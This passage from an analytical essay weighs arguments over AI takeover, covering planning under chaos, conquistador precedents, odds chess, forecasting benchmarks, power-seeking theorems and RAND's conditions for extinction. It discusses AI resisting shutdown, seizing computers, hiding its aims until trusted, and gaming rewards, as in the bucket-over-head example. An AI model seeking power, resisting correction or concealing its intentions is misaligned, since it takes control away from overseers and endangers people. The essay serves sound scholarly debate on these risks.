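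### Planning in an unpredictable world

In their main argument, Barak and Edelman suppose that a machine could outperform all people across many fields and pursue goals over years. They doubt that this would give it a decisive advantage in long-range planning, because much of the world is chaotic in roughly the way the weather is.

In a chaotic system small errors grow quickly. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is e, the error doubles every d days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. The forecast then lasts for

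T = d · log₂(E / e)

days. If errors double every two days, instruments that are 1,000 times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Instruments that are a million times more precise extend it by 40. Each extra day of foresight costs more than the last, and at some point even the best forecaster does no better than someone using a simple rule of thumb, such as the average temperature for the time of year.

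Barak and Edelman therefore expect superior intelligence to matter most over medium time horizons. They cite Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, who advises concentrating on questions where hard thinking helps and skipping those so easy that a rule of thumb answers them or so hard that nobody can. A machine might design a far better bridge than any engineer but be not much better than a good politician at running a country for ten years.

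The argument from chaos works well against elaborate plans that depend on a long chain of correct predictions, but less well against a machine that replans every hour. Chaos limits everyone's foresight, but it doesn't cancel an advantage in speed or resources. A driver who can't predict the traffic two hours ahead can still arrive first by reacting faster at every junction. A strategist can also prepare for several outcomes, or gain enough control over events to make prediction unnecessary, just as a farmer who owns a reservoir doesn't need to know when it will rain.

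A related objection is that many planning problems are too complex for any computer to solve exactly. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, replies that supplying an army in North America also involves NP-hard problems, yet nobody would cite this as a reason Hitler could not have conquered the world. Generals use approximate solutions, and a machine could do the same.

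A reader who commented below Barak and Edelman's essay argued that they would have to show that deep strategy never gives a machine a large advantage, whereas the machine would need only one case in which it does. This asks too much of them, because they claim only that such an advantage is unlikely. But it is a fair complaint about their title, which sounds much more certain.

### People who use AI against an AI with its own plans

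Barak and Edelman also think that most accounts are wrong to compare a machine with people as they are today. By the time a machine could outplan today's humans, people would have powerful AI of their own. The contest would then be between an AI that pursues long-term goals and people who use AI for short-term ones.

A short-term goal, in their sense, is one whose result people can judge on its own merits, such as a piece of software or a bridge design. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until its results are known. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They argue that for people to lose control, firms and countries that used only short-term AI would have to be at a severe disadvantage.

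An AI that advises a human boss has to explain its proposed strategy in terms the boss can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will increase the firm's market share. An AI chief executive could follow a strategy that has no short explanation. A chess engine's queen sacrifice can be like this, since the only justification may be an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a board of directors would trust one blindly.

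Chess is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human and machine teams. As they mention in a footnote, teams of people and engines regularly beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. Major tournaments for such teams seem to have died out, presumably because the human partner no longer contributed anything. They agree that a person in such a team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think chess is unusual because speed matters so much in it. If business or war is more like chess than they expect, a human chief executive might slow the firm down without improving its decisions.

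Barak and Edelman also expected long-range planning to be hard to train. If every action has a small chance q of leading to a dead end, the chance of reaching a reward after H actions is

(1 − q)^H

If q is 1 per cent, a machine gets through 100 actions about 37 per cent of the time but 1,000 only about 4 times in 100,000, which would leave it almost nothing to learn from. Yet METR found that agents in November 2026 could finish some tasks that take people about a week. Developers have evidently found ways around part of the problem, though a week is short compared with the years that Barak and Edelman have in mind.

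Another reader questioned whether the jobs divide so neatly. Mathematicians also pursue long-term strategies. Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, for example, was not obviously useful until Grigori Perelman completed it. If research can require this kind of planning, a machine that becomes a great researcher may also learn some of the skills of a great strategist.

### Intelligence and leadership in Sweden

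To support their view of strategy, Barak and Edelman look at people who already do it as their job. They take their figures from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), a study of Swedish politicians that also covers other occupations. The scores come from cognitive tests Swedish men took when assessed for military service.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, in thousands of kronor |
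|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, the average head of a large firm outscores about 80 per cent of men, and the average doctor about 88 per cent. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leading a large firm, its leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about 3 standard deviations above the mean. The average leader scores well below that level. The economist Samuli Knüpfer, who has studied Swedish chief executives, says in Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* that for every head of a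 large company, there are often more than a hundred employees who score higher on the qualities people associate with managers but never lead.

The figures are good evidence that human institutions don't give power to whoever scores highest on a test, but weaker evidence that intelligence is of little use to people who have power. Among chief executives, the average score rises steadily with the size of the firm, as one would expect if intelligence helped. Doctors' high scores may also reflect medical schools' heavy reliance on academic results when choosing students.

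Leadership probably requires several qualities that don't always go together. A board that insisted on the top 1 per cent in three unrelated qualities, such as intelligence, nerve and charm, would find only one candidate in a million people. Boards therefore have to compromise, so chief executives' average intelligence score would be modest even if every extra point were valuable. Barak and Edelman reasonably reply that large firms pay their leaders about three times what doctors earn, so they could afford to hire exceptional minds if they badly needed them. But this assumes that boards can recognise the right minds, which is doubtful, since Barak and Edelman themselves think that people often disagree about how good a chief executive is.

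This is little evidence about minds outside the human range. Differences in intelligence within a species can matter little while a much larger difference between species matters a great deal. Even if the cleverest chimpanzees rarely led their groups, chimpanzees could still have reason to fear people. The tests also measured how well young men answered questions, whereas a machine's advantages could include copying itself, remembering everything it has read and working without sleep. A developer can also try to build a machine that combines intelligence, nerve and charm, rather than having to choose from existing people as a board does.

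The Swedish figures therefore count against the rule that more intelligence always brings more power, but they can't show the point beyond which more intelligence stops adding power.

### Small forces that conquered empires

Small groups have sometimes defeated far larger ones. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo discusses three cases in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and controlled the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took its emperor hostage when they met. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand European soldiers, had seized ports that let Portugal dominate trade in the Indian Ocean.

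Technology helped, but Kokotajlo doubts that it explains everything. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then gone home. He thinks the other factor was cunning in strategy and diplomacy. The conquistadors knew whom to recruit, when they could break a promise and how to talk their way out of hopeless positions. They managed this while knowing little about the places they invaded and while fighting among themselves. Cortés even had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him.

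Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need only to be somewhat better at strategy than its opponents to take over. It might not need godlike technology or irresistible powers of persuasion, and it could work through people. He imagines one human faction with AI advisers defeating another, and the advisers ending up as the real rulers.

The most important objection, which Matthew Barnett raised in the comments, is that smallpox and other diseases from Europe were the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Smallpox had killed the Inca emperor and much of the leadership before Pizarro arrived, and the civil war that followed had just ended. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa, where people had more immunity to those diseases, until the late nineteenth century.

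Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed. Afonso's case supports him, because neither plague nor civil war explains the Portuguese success. But Afonso wanted only to hold ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire, and disease played a large part in the two conquests that most resemble a takeover.

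The cases are also weaker evidence about intelligence than they first seem. Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' skill to experience, which is culture in Henrich's sense, and doesn't think they were born cleverer than the Aztecs. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa. Kokotajlo suggests that intelligence might give an AI the same advantage that experience gave them, but the history can't show that it would.

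The Spanish conquest of the Aztecs shows how much a small force can gain from other people's quarrels. In the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The allies had good reasons to fight the Aztecs, and the Spanish later betrayed them. A machine might find allies in a divided world in the same way. But if people had their own AI systems and shared information, they might recognise the danger sooner than the Aztecs' enemies did.

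### Chess with missing pieces

Chess allows a more exact test of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources, because the stronger player can start without some pieces. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, played such games against Stockfish, an engine that no human can beat in an even game. Without its queen, Stockfish could not reliably beat titotal. The blogger thinks this undermines the idea that a sufficiently clever AI could find a perfect plan to overcome any disadvantage.

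On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *When do brains beat brawn in chess* blamed the engine's style of play. Stockfish assumes that its opponent will reply perfectly, so when it is far behind, it rates every move as bad and misses chances to confuse a human. Newer versions of another engine, Leela, assume that opponents are strong but make mistakes, and they do far better.

Nineteen players met Leela in Jerusalem in November 2025, in an event described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In most games Leela started without a rook. The people had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Without a rook it won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5, which is a score of 71 per cent. Chess ratings turn such scores into a measure of strength:

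expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

D is the difference between the players' ratings. A score of 71 per cent corresponds to a rating lead of about 155 points. Leela's opponents had an average rating of 2166, so it performed like a player rated 2321, roughly the level of the title below international master. The people who beat it had to play with at least 97 per cent accuracy, as measured by another engine.

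Leela lost most of its ability to make up for missing pieces when people had time to think. In fast games without a rook, where each side had about three minutes plus two seconds a move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. Its performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in slower games. A player rated 600 points above an opponent would expect to score about 97 per cent.

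Practice also helped human players. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to come out ahead of Leela over 30 fast games in which Leela played without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Several grandmasters failed before Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize with a score of 20 to 14 after losing on the first day. Xiong said that many earlier games against a version that played without a queen had helped him a lot.

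These results show that a large material advantage does not make people safe from a better player, though it helps them far more when they can slow the game down and learn from their losses. In a real conflict, people might not be able to do either. Unlike a chess player, who knows that a game has begun and can lose a hundred times before winning a prize, they might not notice an attempted takeover until it was well advanced, and might not get a second chance.

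Other differences favour people. If a machine ran on one company's servers while everyone else controlled the armies, banks and power stations, it would start with a much greater handicap than a missing rook. Chess also has no chance events or hidden information, so it rewards deep calculation more than most of life does.

### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting world events is closer to the judgement that strategy requires, because the outcomes of elections, wars and company decisions depend on chance and on what other people do. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They thought that people were already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which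 the persuasion experiments of 2026 did not test.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. Both teams assign probabilities to the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, typical questions were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

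100 · ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability that team gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it 50 per cent and the professionals gave it 61, the bots score about −20. Zero means that both teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
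| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was 0.26 points per question, equivalent to giving a 50.13 per cent chance to an outcome the bots gave 50 per cent. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 93.5 per cent of the time (p = 0.935). The test is also too imprecise to prove that the teams are equally good. In the spring, the results were consistent with anything from a lead of 4.87 points for the professionals to a lead of 2.37 for the bots.

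People did a little better when scored individually. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team made it perform worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, which suggests that a few good bots are better than a large number of them.

Other comparisons give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting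 contest open to people and machines. But people had taken the top two places in the spring, and luck plays a large part in a single contest.

Narayanan and Kapoor can point out that their prediction still holds in the Metaculus comparison. Trained people were slightly ahead, and the scores look as one would expect if machines had reached a ceiling set by chance. Their critics can point out that a gap of 20 points almost vanished in a year. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. The forecaster de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, who had thought a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people, now thinks they are close. (He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters.)

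Both readings fit the results so far, because progress that is about to level off at the best human performance looks the same as progress that is about to pass it. The bots' small gain between spring and summer was well within the range of chance, so it can't show whether they are slowing down. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that the next results will have implications well beyond forecasting. If AI levels off near the best human forecasters, something about the human level may be special, and AI may level off in other skills too. If it far surpasses them, people should expect the same in other skills. Alexander thought in July that the answer would be fairly clear within a year and decisive within two.

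The result may be less decisive for long-range strategy, because Metaculus's questions usually resolve within months. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, warns that this limits what anyone can conclude from them. Barak and Edelman would expect machines to do well over periods that short. Their claim concerns plans that take years, for which there is much less evidence. For example, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They put the chance at 1 and 2.2 per cent, but there are too few similar treaties on record to judge those estimates against.

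The contests also compare people with machines. Comparing people who use AI with machines that work alone would test Barak and Edelman's argument more directly. A professional who consulted the bots might beat both teams or, as in chess, might do no better than copy the bots.

A machine can gain from being faster and cheaper than people, even if its judgement is no better. One AI forecaster took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave 7 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10. A machine that does this for hundreds of questions a week can find opportunities that people don't have time to look for. The founder of one forecasting company told Alexander that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a website where people bet on future events. The founder didn't expect growth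 to continue at that rate, which would have produced about $114 billion after another seven months, because the AI had already taken most of the easiest profits and competitors had started using similar AI.

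## Whether a capable machine would seek power over people

The AI that turned $35 into $2 million gained a kind of power, since money helps with almost any objective. But it traded because people had set it up to trade. To dominate people, a system would have to gain power that nobody meant it to have, and keep gaining it until it could override anyone who objected. Whether a system with the planning and strategic awareness to do this would try depends on its propensities.

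### Where the wish to dominate comes from

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) that people confuse intelligence with a drive for dominance because the two went together in the history of primates. Natural selection gave animals both intelligence, which helped them survive and breed, and a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, so in this view their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

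LeCun and Zador use elephants as one of their examples. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The males are presumably about as clever as the females, so intelligence can't explain the difference. LeCun and Zador suspect that testosterone does.

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar argument in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, adapted from a 2018 book. He says that being smart is different from wanting something, and that the two occur together in people only because evolution is competitive. As an analogy, he points out that jet planes fly better than eagles, but nobody expects them to swoop down and seize cattle.

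Pinker also rejects stories in which a machine does terrible harm by accident, such as the one where an AI told to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips, including people. He argues that these stories depend on engineers who are brilliant enough to build such a machine but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also depend on a machine that can rearrange matter but can't work out what its instructions meant.

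### Power as a means to other ends

The usual reply accepts much of this. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, which is close to Pinker's point that being smart is different from wanting something. But a machine with no desire to rule could still have a reason to gain power, because power helps with most other goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this idea, known as instrumental convergence, in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in 2012. Survival is the simplest case. As Stuart Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine might therefore resist being switched off just because it had a job to finish, even if it had no survival instinct.

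Instrumental convergence answers the argument from evolution fairly well. It doesn't need to show that a machine would misunderstand its instructions, because by Pinker's own distinction, a machine could understand exactly what people meant and still pursue a different goal if its training had given it one. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) describes some small cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One program, trained to open chests with keys, also learned to treat the keys as a goal, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Another, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see the plants.

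Thorstad doubts that such failures would grow into a catastrophe, because the programs that failed were very simple and language models understand much more. Russell had imagined a machine that gives everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. When Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The refusal is good evidence that the model understood the moral problem, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do with real tools and a difficult task. AI agents broke into real companies' systems in 2026, although they could presumably have explained why people object to that.

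### Five goals and three options

Suppose a machine can start work at once, get more computers first, or let people switch it off. The table gives invented chances of success for five possible goals. The last two are adapted from examples in the philosopher Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*.

| Final goal | Start at once | Get more computers first | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Develop a malaria vaccine | 20% | 60% | 0% |
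| Prove a hard theorem | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Protect a wetland for a century | 5% | 40% | 0% |
| Deliver milk within ten minutes | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Be switched off today | 0% | 0% | 100% |

More computers would help a machine achieve three of the five goals, although none of the three involves ruling people. A machine whose goal is to deliver the milk would do better to start at once, because stopping to collect computers would make the milk late.

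However, something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because of the time it would take. For the machine, the main cost might be risk. Suppose it could get the computers only by seizing them, and people would catch it and switch it off with probability p. If w is its chance of success when it starts at once and h is its chance with the extra computers, seizing them pays only if

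(1 − p) · h > w

So p must be below 67 per cent for the vaccine, 80 per cent for the theorem and 87.5 per cent for the wetland, and the machine with the worst prospects has the most reason to take the risk.

The machines might also care about the people whose computers they took. Suppose each machine values success at 1 and counts the harm of seizing the computers as a loss of 0.5. Even with no risk of being caught, seizing them is then worth only 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the vaccine machine, compared with 0.2 for starting at once. The other two machines would also leave the computers alone. If the harm counted for only 0.1, all three would seize them.

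Thorstad makes the same point about people. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe therefore has to show that machines would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power is useful or that machines would pursue some of it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare machines with countries, which seek power but don't necessarily wipe out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the people in those competing countries.

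### Counting the goals that favour power

The table's goals were hand-picked, so three out of five proves nothing about goals in general. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, found a way to count goals without picking them. Here is a simplified version of their main example:

```
start --+-- off ------ shut down
        |
        +-- left ----- A
        |
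        +-- right --+- B
                    |
                    +- C
```

The machine can't turn back, and it stays permanently in the final state it reaches, of which there are four. Its goal is a reward function, which gives each state a number, say 3, 2, 1 or 0, with each number used once. The machine heads for the state with the 3. There are 24 ways to assign the numbers. Shutdown gets the 3 in 6 of them, A in 6, and B or C in 12. Staying on is therefore best for 18 of the 24 goals, and going right is best twice as often as going left. If the right-hand branch led to 98 states instead of two, shutdown would be best for only one goal in a hundred.

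The general theorem works the same way. Take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. If the futures one action leads to include a copy of the futures another action leads to, then under certain conditions on the environment, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. Turner and colleagues mean this when they write that most reward functions favour keeping options open.

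They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent could collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over reward functions. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The fork that leads to B or C has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

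The idea applies even to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one fixed screen, but a living player can reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

The proofs cover agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the results to many other ways of making decisions. Neither result shows that a machine would take power from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense, but write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

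### What the counting leaves out

Thorstad's first complaint is that the theorem applies most clearly to shutdown, and a machine can resist shutdown without wanting to disempower anyone. Resistance would matter a great deal if a machine were already trying to take over, because people could not simply turn it off, but it doesn't show that a machine would try to take over.

Another objection is that the count depends on how someone draws the tree. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can move among but never leave. If Dreamland had ten states, the small tree above would have thirteen final states, and ten goals in thirteen would favour Dreamland. Engineers could then make machines safe by adding a Dreamland, if the count is a good guide to behaviour. If instead a clever machine would see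 that the ten states are much the same, the count is a poor guide and doesn't support the argument about shutdown either.

Defenders could reply that a running machine can produce results that really differ, such as a cured disease or a drained lake, whereas the states in Dreamland differ only on paper. That seems right, but then someone has to judge which differences a machine's goals would depend on, and the theorem was supposed to avoid such judgements.

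The most damaging objection is that shuffling a goal shows little about which goals a machine is likely to have. Suppose someone can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most people value helping far above the other three. If those values were shuffled among the four actions, 18 of the 24 possible arrangements would favour a crime, the same share that favoured staying on in the small tree. This doesn't mean that a typical passer-by had a 75 per cent chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing doesn't shuffle people's values, and training doesn't shuffle a machine's.

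*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) makes the same complaint, that such theorems assume almost nothing about a machine's designers. At most, they show that designers need to use some judgement. An older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares has a similar weakness. Its machine strips resources from any region of the universe where it has less to lose than it could gain elsewhere. If its goals give little weight to the region where people live, they do badly. But if its designers make it give that region the most weight, the same mathematics implies that it brings resources to them.

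The theorem remains a useful warning about machines with arbitrary goals. Real machines' goals will be more or less arbitrary depending on how well training works, and this kind of mathematics can't establish that.

### Random goals and near-absolute power

Researchers disagree about how much would follow even if a machine's goals were random. Gallow assumes random desires and finds that a rational agent would lean towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and offer more choices later, but finds no such tendency towards survival, resources or technology. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, however, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

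Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a more positive result. Tarsney assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which means it weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. The agent's goals are random. No outcome is favoured in advance, and the agent may have any preferences as long as it cares about something. Its power is the range of probabilities that its choices can give to the possible outcomes.

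If one position offers everything that another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is certain to choose it and will take at least a small risk to get it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a running machine can often do nothing and get the same result as if it had been shut down.

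Real choices are rarely so clear, because most open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict an agent's choice in every case. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In position X, the agent can rule out any one of them and leave the rest equally likely. In position Y, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

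| Agent | Expected utility in X | Expected utility in Y |
|---|---|---|
| Happy with every outcome except one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Happy with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please chooses X and one that is hard to please chooses Y, so predicting the choice requires knowing something about the agent's goals.

Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser could prefer another position to it, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek power, is therefore a better guide to a machine with a good chance of near-total control than to one among many strong rivals. With strong rivals, trying to seize power would be risky and take many resources. Even a machine with a good chance of near-total control might not try if it already expected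 to get most of what it wanted.

Tarsney doesn't argue that real machines will have random goals, and allows that their training may make them averse to seeking power. But, as Tarsney points out, an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough cause for worry.

### When a machine's gain is people's loss

A machine could gain a lot of power without people losing any of theirs. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so willing to defer to the others that any one of them could choose the toppings, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. They become rivals only when they want different things and stop giving way.

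In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes power to do things from power over others. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer gains the power to do many things with the money it brings in, and the patients gain too. Illegitimate power over someone, by contrast, always disempowers that person. Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, so an argument that moves from it straight to human disempowerment changes the meaning of "power" halfway through.

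Bales describes three harms that people could suffer. The first is domination, in which machines illegitimately control what people do. The second is losing the ability to build good lives, for example because people lack food and shelter. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its say in how civilisation develops. Disenfranchisement is closest to the broader worry that people would no longer decide their own future.

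A machine might seek control over people to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that these motives apply only within a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A machine below it is too weak to control people, and one far above it has no use for their labour and nothing to fear from them. The zone might not exist, but if it does, machines that improve gradually may pass through it. Force would also have to work better than trade. War harms even the winner, and people under attack could fight back with AI systems of their own.

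A machine could also harm people without trying to control them, by taking land, energy or materials they need, even if it neither needed nor feared them. This risk depends most on the scope of the machine's goal. A system that has to advise on one share trade within the next minute needs very few resources, while one that has to make as much money as possible, for ever, could always use more.

Even a machine with such a goal might take the rest of the galaxy but leave people alone on Earth, perhaps because their weapons made the planet not worth seizing. People could then live well but have no influence over nearly everything that happened. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but accepts that others may not call it disempowerment.

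To get from powerful machines to radical disempowerment, Bales thinks that several further claims need support:

- **Goals:** some machines pursue goals, some of those goals are very broad and reward gaining power, and people can't control them well enough to keep them compatible with human flourishing.
- **Means:** such machines are much more capable than people at the relevant tasks, outnumber them, and receive a lot of power from them voluntarily.
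- **Circumstances:** the Goldilocks zone exists, force works better than cooperation, and machines gain power in ways that take it from others.

Not all of these claims have to be true for people to lose control. The argument about resources, for example, doesn't depend on the Goldilocks zone. Even if all the claims were true, loss of control would not be certain. Bales considers the case fairly strong if machines turn out as capable and insatiable as Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect, but in 2024 judged the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative. Bales guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to prevent it.

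## What a machine would need besides intelligence

A machine with a reason to seek power would still have to get it, and it would start as a program on computers that people own and can unplug. It would need access to important systems, people who help it or fail to notice what it is doing, material resources, and a way to keep running. How much of each it would need depends on whether it set out to rule people or kill them.

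### What extinction would take

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Their hypothesis, as Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the population.

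The researchers looked at whether an AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. If an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. They still considered engineered diseases a plausible extinction threat, though an AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but a secret industrial effort to release much more potent greenhouse gases might not.

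The hypothesis therefore didn't hold up completely. Vermeer concludes that wiping out humanity would be very hard for an AI but not impossible, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. The team thinks an AI would fail unless it met four conditions:

- It has extinction as an objective.
- It controls the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help, and can hide what it is doing for long enough.
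- It can carry on without people, because killing the last survivors would take work long after society had collapsed.

Needing all four makes success much less likely. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance, all four would hold less than 1 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher because they aren't independent. For example, an AI that was very good at persuasion could also persuade people to give it access to the physical systems.

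Critics object that a superintelligent machine wouldn't be limited to three methods that people already know about. That is a good reason not to treat the study as proof of safety, but it doesn't show that a better method exists. A stronger criticism is that conquerors rarely take control by killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands surrendered the next day, after the deaths of roughly one in 8,000 of its 9 million people in that attack. But Germany had already invaded and could have bombed other cities, so a machine would need comparable force behind its threats.

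In some ways, a machine would need less to dominate people than to kill them all. It could keep people alive to run its power stations, and it wouldn't have to reach every remote island. It could also decide to kill everyone later, when nobody could stop it. But domination would also require it to keep overruling billions of people who might organise against it.

### Access that people grant

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that an AI's power depends on what people allow it to do, so safety efforts should focus on limiting that power. They expect organisations to trust a system with important decisions only after it has proved reliable with less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible broke traffic laws and stole the clips, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let such a system run a factory.

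This is a good reply to stories about machines that misunderstand simple instructions, because such machines would fail early and publicly. It is weaker against the possibility of a machine that behaves well until it has enough access to misbehave. Such a machine would pass every early test, and people would trust it because of its good record.

People also grant access for convenience. Consumer agents can read a user's email and buy things through accounts the user has connected. Each agent has only a small part of one person's authority, but copies of the same model may work for many people. If a million users each let a model spend £100 without asking, its copies could spend £100 million, even though nobody had decided to trust it with a large sum. The copies would have to coordinate to use that money for a purpose of their own, and the company that runs them could disconnect them all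 at once.

The journalist Timothy Lee thinks keeping people in control of the physical world is a better defence than trying to ensure that every AI has good goals. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (Understanding AI, 2023), he points out that a rogue AI would start with no control over workers, infrastructure or natural resources. He wants on-site workers to run power stations and other critical systems on separate networks, and people to keep control of military drones.

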